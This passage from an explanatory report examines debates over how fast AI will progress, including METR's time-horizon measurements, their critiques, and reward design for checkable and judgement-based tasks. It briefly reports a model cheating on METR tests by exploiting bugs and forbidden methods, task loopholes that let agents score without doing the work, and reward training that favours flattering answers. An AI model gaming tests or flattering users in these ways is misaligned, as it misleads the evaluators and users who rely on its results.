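Sutton and Javed reject artificial training data as a way round this. They argue that any simulated world is much smaller than the real one, and that people who already understand the subject have to design it. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out much of the problem themselves before they could build a simulator for it.

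One of the interviewers, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and get good results. Javed replied that their engineers repeatedly compare the simulator with real roads and correct it, and that he wants the agent to do this itself. Huang also pointed out that assistants remember facts about their users. Javed agreed that such context changes how a model behaves, but thinks a system must also be able to change its weights.

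The technical obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which updating an entire network on one new example damages what it already knew. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, most of them very low, so that a new example changes only the relevant parts of the network. The network would also keep adding randomly initialised units to give it new material to learn with.

Sutton's theory predicts that AI will do well where the rules are known and badly where it must discover them. In mathematics and Go, the rules specify exactly what each move does. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero learned models of board games and Atari games and used them to plan, so Sutton's claim that no AI had learned a model of its world and then planned with it is too strong. Javed's narrower claim, that no system plans with abstract concepts it has discovered for itself, is harder to refute. Sutton's prediction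 fits Patel's experience of models that prove theorems but can't learn to edit his podcast.

Frozen weights were still the norm in 2026, with exceptions. Javed mentioned the coding tool Cursor, which updates some of its models using data from many users. This improves the shared model but doesn't let one customer teach it something specific.

Optimists reply that language models may be the starting point for learning from experience rather than an alternative to it. Patel put this view to Sutton in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*. Javed partly agrees, since he has no objection to pretraining. But he thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with algorithms that also learn how to learn, whereas Patel has described ways of giving existing models the ability to learn from experience.

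Even if Sutton is right, AI progress may not be delayed for long. He hopes to have "massively superior" continual learning within a couple of years. If he succeeds, his criticism of today's models would be correct and progress would probably speed up.

### Kapoor and Narayanan on messy work

Williams recommends "responsible scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly and disputes only how fast and how far its effects will go. One of his examples is the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is transformative like electricity or the internet, but not a new species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that they expect AI capabilities "to continue improving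 quickly", but also see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks.

Narayanan gave the fullest recent version of the argument in a July talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely begun. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. The gains came after about 40 years, once they had rearranged whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

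Narayanan also thinks that AI's reliability lags behind its ability. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it may fail unpredictably 30% of the time on all of them. A company could safely hand over work to the first agent but not to the second. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined measured this difference. The team tested whether agents were consistent, coped with small changes, could detect their own failures and avoided irreparable damage. Over about two years of models from three leading companies, ability rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

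Those points are hard to interpret without the starting level. A rise from 85% to 95% would remove two-thirds of all failures, while a rise from 40% to 50% would remove only a sixth. The result does show that buyers can't infer reliability from an ability score.

In software engineering, Narayanan separates deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. He estimates that writing and debugging was only about a third of the work before AI. If AI makes a fraction f of a job s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by:

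1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes one third of a job 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only about 1.5 times faster. Optimists can accept this arithmetic but doubt that the share will stay at one third, because later systems may also take over much of the deciding and delivering.

Other obstacles lie outside the model. Some of the knowledge that doctors and lawyers use is tacit, so somebody has to make it available to an AI system before the system can help. Clinical trials can require thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. Weather forecasts a year ahead are impossible for any intelligence, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow until the prediction is useless. Narayanan believes that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits and that people are already close to them. He gives little evidence about how many tasks are like this, although that number determines how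 much superhuman ability could improve on human work.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also tested part of their view. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

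The two men's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. When automated reviews found the same flaws that the experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing their approach.

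Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges these problems, as well as the risk that Kapoor and Narayanan's known views influenced the study. Its members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early ideas, which better agent software might fix.

Patel replies that recombining known ideas may be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that doing so will make systems faster and cheaper, but doubt that it will produce explosive progress.

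In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in a few narrow areas of mathematics. Events since then have weakened his case on creativity. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. In *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, the mathematician Lin Lin (2026) concludes that AI now does mathematics better than anyone who has ever lived, but adds that many scientists in other fields, especially those who run experiments, feel very differently. Narayanan's distinction between checkable and open-ended work roughly predicts this split, though he underestimated what AI would do on checkable work.

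### Erdil's reasons for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, also expects delay but puts more weight on computing power. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, alongside his colleague Tamay Besiroglu, he argued that each past leap in AI ability had needed an enormous increase in computation. Like Todd and Patel, he thinks this growth in computing can't last, so only a few more such leaps may be possible before progress slows.

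He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that some intellectually demanding tasks are easy for machines while some everyday ones are hard. Evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while people have done algebra for only a few thousand. AI's success at mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how soon it will master skills that seem effortless to people.

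Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could set off an intelligence explosion by themselves. New ideas need experiments, which need chips, and many useful abilities may depend on data that only wide use in the economy can supply. He compared talk of such an explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", which would leave out the changes in trade, law, farming and finance that came with it. Optimists reply that automated researchers could get much more out of each chip by finding better methods in small experiments.

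Erdil is hardly a pessimist about the technology. Patel was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in their November debate. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion before 2029 above 50%, well over Erdil's figure, and Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But both thought the risk was already high enough to need a serious plan.

### Barriers named by people who expect scaling to work

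People who believe in the current method also see serious gaps in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, asked experts inside and outside the institute what keeps current systems from automating most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* explains that the interviewers chose mostly people who think scaling language models further will be enough. The answers therefore don't represent expert opinion as a whole, but they can't be explained by hostility to language models.

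AISI combined the interviews with a literature review and a workshop, and identified eight limitations. Its public summary discusses six:

- Systems do less well on tasks that are hard to verify, such as strategic decisions whose effects appear years later.
- They struggle to stay on course through long tasks.
- They cope poorly with messy surroundings. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine, the business made no profit.
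- They make confident mistakes and often misjudge how much they know.
- They don't learn on the job as people do.
- They rarely produce original insights of scientific value.

Most interviewees agreed that AI's lack of original insight was a major shortcoming. It would be especially serious if, as some believed, automated AI research is one of the most likely routes to AI that could automate most cognitive work. The interviewees disagreed about the importance of learning on the job. Some thought AI could not automate most cognitive work without continual learning, while AISI lists larger or better-used working memory as another possible route to adaptability.

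Parts of the list are already out of date. AISI wrote that people still had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours, but the best systems have since passed that mark in software. AI has also produced original mathematics. The barriers that Sutton, Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise, which involve judgement, messy surroundings and learning on the job, have held up better.

### The questions of fact in dispute

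The optimists and the various sceptics disagree about the answers to these questions:

1. Does the ability to finish longer test tasks mean that AI can do longer real jobs? The optimists rely heavily on this trend, while Narayanan thinks tests leave out much of what makes an agent useful.
2. Does training on checkable tasks improve judgement? Patel expects enough carry-over to automate AI research. Marcus sees no evidence of general carry-over, and Kapoor and Narayanan see a widening gap.
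3. How much of the delay in ordinary work comes from weaknesses in AI, and how much from regulation, slow feedback and the way organisations work? Better models would shorten only some of these delays.
4. Is reliability improving fast enough for people to stop checking the results? Wiblin attributes the success of recent agents to falling error rates, whereas Narayanan's team found only modest gains.
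5. Can AI master an unfamiliar setting without changing its weights? Sutton says it can't, Chollet wants proof on new tasks, and AISI's interviewees were divided over continual learning.
6. Can computing power keep growing, and can better methods replace it if it doesn't? Erdil expects shortages to slow progress, while Kokotajlo expects automated research to overcome them.
7. Can AI speed up its own development before it has the abilities that the sceptics say are missing? Patel now thinks so, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the result would be explosive.

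## What the trend in task length shows

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress start from one graph, on which METR plots the length of task that AI agents can complete against each model's release date. The line has risen steeply since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the graph helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. They also point out that the graph shows a statistical estimate rather than a physical quantity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The estimate depends on which tasks METR sets, which people it times on them and what curve it fits.

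### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score. The original set of 170, described by Kwa and colleagues, had 66 single-step tasks that take a person at most 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven eight-hour projects in machine-learning research.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The original study drew on more than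 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR had no human times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths.

Next, each agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, such as how much faster a program runs, an attempt succeeds if its score reaches a threshold based on human performance.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the agent's chance of success is:

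p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The curve uses the logarithm of human time on the assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope β of 0.6 per doubling. To find its 80% horizon:

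1. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.
2. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than 16 hours.
3. Since 2^2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours.

The same curve gives this agent a 92% chance on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 64-hour one. These proportions are realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They also found that both had doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days for 80% horizons and every 207 days for 50% horizons.

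If the curve were accurate at its far end, the agent's 99% horizon would be less than five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

### What a two-hour horizon means

METR (2026) defines a time horizon as the amount of human labour an agent can replace half the time. This is easily mistaken for the length of time the agent can work alone, but the agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, partly because it can often write a program in one go.

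A long task must also have parts that depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

AI agents are more consistent on any one task than their overall success rates suggest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every attempt is like a coin toss. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI models. If attempts were independent, METR's curve would imply that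 about 60% of sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A user can't necessarily tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail, though.

The people METR times on its tasks are skilled but new to the project, like newly hired contractors. When Kwa and colleagues used a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. Agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might take a maintainer between one and three. The maintainer's time is the relevant one for a company choosing between an agent and its own experienced engineer.

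### The record from 2019 to November 2026

METR published its first results in March 2025. In the version of the study that includes OpenAI's o3, the 50% horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. It doubles every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), which METR rounds to seven months. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was above the trend line by more than chance would easily explain, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

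A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, so doubling every 7 months multiplies it by about 3.3 and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time human work, in about two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the test, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, for a total of 228. Many of the removed or updated tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

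The revision left the long-run trend unchanged but made recent growth look faster:

| Models included | Original tasks: doubling time | Growth per year | Revised tasks: doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 197 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 89 days | 17× |

The top row is stable partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, the change came from both ends of the period. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". That is fair for the long-run figure but understates the effect on growth since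 2024, where the revision raised the yearly factor from 10 to 17.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the revision, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year. It also predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up such a large share of developers' computing budgets that its share could no longer grow as quickly.

The revised test soon became too easy. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. If an agent solves nearly everything, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and its estimated position depends on a few results. METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and refitting the curve. When a sample leaves out most of the few tasks that the agent failed, the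 estimated horizon rises sharply.

METR's time-horizon estimates for recent models are very uncertain. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the revised tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wider interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She did not take the 12 hours literally but still concluded that the forecasts she had made weeks earlier were much too conservative.

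METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the revised suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That model was the last point added before the test changed, so for the next six months METR's published record could not show whether growth had continued, slowed or sped up.

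On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which assessed public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. In the full title, they also describe these abilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the originals. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models did less well at work requiring judgement than at coding.

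The update therefore extends the evidence for exponential growth past the point where the old test stopped working. But timing people on longer tasks takes many more hours of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a month-long task would take 668 hours, over a quarter of all the human working time behind the original study. As tasks get longer, METR has to rely more on estimates of how long a person would need.

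### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's own data from the 228 revised tasks. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible function f, which could take any smooth shape that never falls:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and f converts a task's human time into its difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line. Over most of the range, f was close to straight, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

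Equal distances on METR's graph can represent unequal amounts of progress. Increases in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold, but the second requires a much larger improvement in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by fitting them to some task families and predicting results on the others. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period, and some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincided. The flat stretch therefore affects the record of progress in 2023 and 2024 more than estimates for later models.

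The flat stretch changes the trend line surprisingly little. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability, α, after stretching and shifting the scale to fit METR's graph. The result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match). By assuming a straight line, METR smoothed over the flat stretch and still produced a very good graph of ability on these tasks, though the minutes on its vertical axis were less accurate than the shape of the line.

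### Errors in the human times

METR's formula treats the human completion time for each task as exact, although it may come from one or two successful attempts or from an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's testers were unrepresentative by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 16 hours might be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

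Errors in the recorded human times can change the horizons without changing the doubling time. If every human time were twice what METR recorded, every model's horizon would double, and the line on a logarithmic graph would move up without changing its slope. An error affects the doubling time only if it is proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, or the reverse.

Failed human attempts are one possible source of such an error. METR averages only the successes, and in the original study people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks outside the very short set. Those who failed might have needed far longer to finish, so the recorded time can understate how long a hard task would take a typical professional. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Leaving out failures makes METR's figures too low, but its use of people unfamiliar with the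 project makes them too high for comparing agents with experienced staff.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models by more than those of older models, and the true growth would be faster than it reports. To check this, METR would have to release more data on who attempted which task.

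### The choice of tasks and curve

A more basic criticism of the graph is that its shape comes from METR's choices about what to test and how to analyse the results. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) objected to people using "just 14 samples" to draw conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive, the rivalry between the United States and China, and how good individual models are.

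The same critic found a poor fit in METR's first headline result. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and a smooth curve could fit that sudden drop only by underestimating its performance on shorter ones. The example is good evidence that a single horizon can be far off, but it doesn't show that the method exaggerates progress, because here the method made the model look weaker than its results on one- to two-hour tasks would suggest.

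METR's own data also show a jump where two sets of tasks meet. Agents do noticeably better on the single-step tasks of under a minute than the curve predicts from their results on slightly longer ones. Early models could do little except the shortest tasks, so the oldest part of the trend depends mainly on the short set and the recent part on another. To address this, Kwa and colleagues left out the short set and fitted a trend only to models from 2023 to 2025. When they extended that line backwards, it agreed with the full record since 2019.

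METR calculates each AI model's time horizon from that model's successes and failures, without using its release date, so the statistical method does not build exponential growth into the result. If successive models had stopped improving, the graph would have gone flat. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other aspects of the method, regard the exponential growth as a purely empirical finding and don't challenge it.

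METR also found that exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a particular date. It rejected an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. It added that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different predictions of where growth stops. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, and also not to treat the exponential fit as evidence that there is none. Jonas Moss, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in February 2026 that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories and that its 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

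A stronger defence is that Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks that METR had not designed, the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and again found exponential growth. The horizon on those bugs doubled about every 70 days, roughly half the 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suspect that the time labels explain some of the gap. The labels estimate how long a maintainer would need, and may understate a newcomer's time most severely for the easiest bugs. That would make the older models' horizons look too short and the growth since then too fast.

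In domains further from software, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model might complete programming tasks that take a person a day but fail at other work that takes a person a few minutes.

In some fields, task length is not a meaningful measure of AI ability, because the time a person needs for a task poorly predicts whether AI will succeed. On METR's software tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relationship, one by METR on questions about videos and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues on a broad range of job tasks.

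If the slope in the earlier example were 0.1 per doubling instead of 0.6, the formula would give an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours an 80% horizon of about four seconds. When success depends this weakly on task length, readers can learn almost nothing from a horizon in hours about which tasks the agent can do. The success rate can still rise from year to year, and researchers can still track it.

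### Direction, rate and hours

Newer AI agents complete software tasks that their predecessors could not, and this upward trend holds with METR's original and revised tasks, SWE-bench Verified, Nguyen and Fithian's curves, and ErnestScribbler's corrected human times. These analyses share a good deal of data, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be, but they do show that no single statistical choice produced the trend.

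There is good evidence that the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled roughly every six to seven months, on average, since 2019. Since 2023 it has probably doubled faster, roughly every four to five and a half months. The very short doubling times measured since 2024 depend on a few models and on which tasks METR includes, so they are a poor basis for forecasting several years ahead.

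The absolute hours are much less certain. "Sixteen hours" means that an AI system has an even chance of completing a well-specified software task that would take a skilled newcomer 16 hours, and the human times behind that figure may be off by a factor of two. Optimists can reply that errors of this size hardly affect a forecast if growth continues. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which takes about eight months at the slower rate and four at the faster one. Even the 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers would take about two and a half years to close at the slower rate. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument about their own measurements. They say that even if these were wrong by a factor of ten, AI systems would still reach week-long software tasks within a decade.

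This reply works for errors that stay constant, but not for tasks where AI improves more slowly or where length hardly affects its success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's graph and are growing more slowly.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, so nobody can show that ability is growing exponentially. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a clear example of this problem. However, forecasting when agents will complete week-long software projects requires only a stable relationship between the date and the length of task that agents can complete.

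No one knows whether the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans will stay stable for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect it to remain nearly linear once tasks take longer than a day. Another stretch where difficulty barely rises with task length could let agents move from day-long to month-long tasks with little real improvement. If difficulty rose steeply instead, agents could be held up for years even while their underlying ability grew as fast as before.

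## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that need judgement

METR's graph of task length is based mostly on tasks that a computer can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 these included tasks that take a person about a working week. But research, law and management also involve choices that no test can score, such as which problem to spend the next month on. If skill at checkable tasks carries over to those choices, the trend can guide expectations about progress well beyond software. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics and still need people to decide what to build and investigate.

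### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for each attempt that marks it as better or worse than others. One common method works like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem several times, say 16.
2. A set of tests, a known answer or a proof checker gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125.
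4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a huge supply of problems near the limit of the model's ability, and a check cheap enough to run on every attempt.

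Expert ratings are far too slow to collect at the scale of automated tests. In a project described in Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, experts needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one objection to a short philosophical argument. At ten minutes each, a million ratings would take one person about 83 years of full-time work, while a company with enough computers can run a million short software tests in a day.

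Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks with less easily checked answers may not have had the same boost. But easily checked tasks don't always improve faster. Another measure, WeirdML V2, asks models to write unusual machine-learning programs without outside tools, and it showed no clear speed-up even though a computer scores the results. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. The WeirdML V2 data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

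Mechanical checks have loopholes too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Developers can close a loophole in a test once somebody finds it, but it is harder to correct a human grader's preference for confident prose.

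### Rewards for work that no machine can mark

The oldest substitute for a mechanical check is human preference. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

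An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Developers then train the main model to produce high-scoring answers. This works well for tone and clarity, which readers can judge immediately. But readers also tend to like answers that agree with them, and they miss errors they lack the knowledge to recognize. Cooper and colleagues point out that a more capable model could have worse judgement if its developer trained it harder to please users. They add that safety training might make a model less willing to question widely accepted ideas, which is much of what philosophers do.

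Written criteria, often called rubrics, break quality into smaller questions. For a legal memo, an expert might ask whether it cites the right statute, gives the filing deadline and identifies the weakest point in the client's case. Graders agree on such questions more readily than on whether the memo is good. But a memo can meet every criterion and still give bad advice if the decisive fact in the case isn't on the list. Training a model to satisfy the list also pushes it to mention every item, including irrelevant ones.

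Developers can also have another AI model do the grading, with or without a rubric. This is cheap enough to run on millions of attempts, but the grader may have the same blind spots as the model it is grading. Cooper and colleagues give an example. An argument claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
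3. Therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

A critic's objection that the first premise already contains an "ought" fails, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. A better objection is that the second premise contains it, since calling all that person's beliefs true means endorsing the moral ones. Three human raters scored the strength of the first objection between 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but using such a score as a training reward would have taught another model to write more objections like it.

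When developers select strongly for a grader's approval, they tend to pick answers it overrates, even if it has no systematic bias. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers and the grader's random errors each have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will, on average, score about 3.5 points above the mean, but its true quality will be only about 1.8 points above the mean. A perfect grader would have picked an answer about 2.5 points above the mean. Training can make this problem worse because a model can learn any regular pattern in the grader's mistakes.

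Model graders can still be useful. In the study of open-ended research by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, automated reviews caught the same flaws as the human experts, although the agents did little to fix them.

### Mathematics as the strongest case for carry-over

Proving a famous conjecture seems to take judgement. Nobody can write out the steps in advance, so the solver has to choose an approach, notice when it is failing and sometimes invent new mathematical objects. AI did this repeatedly in 2026, and mathematicians checked the results in several ways.

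By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

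Many of the autumn's results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people only have to confirm that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can find even slightly better approximations to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve. As Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, that proof was in Lean too, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

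The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, took 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. The proof was released on 20 November, and the Lean community certified it the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both this proof and a later 76,000-line version with separate computer checks.

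OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, half of a Millennium Prize problem, passed both a computer check and a review by five outside experts. The reviewers, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), also wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, a problem that a proof checker cannot detect.

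Easy checking can't explain all this success. For decades, anyone could have checked a proposed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but nobody had a correct one. If a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success per try, a million tries raise that chance only to about one in a million. A checker becomes valuable once the model is good enough at proposing answers, and that skill has to come from something other than the checker.

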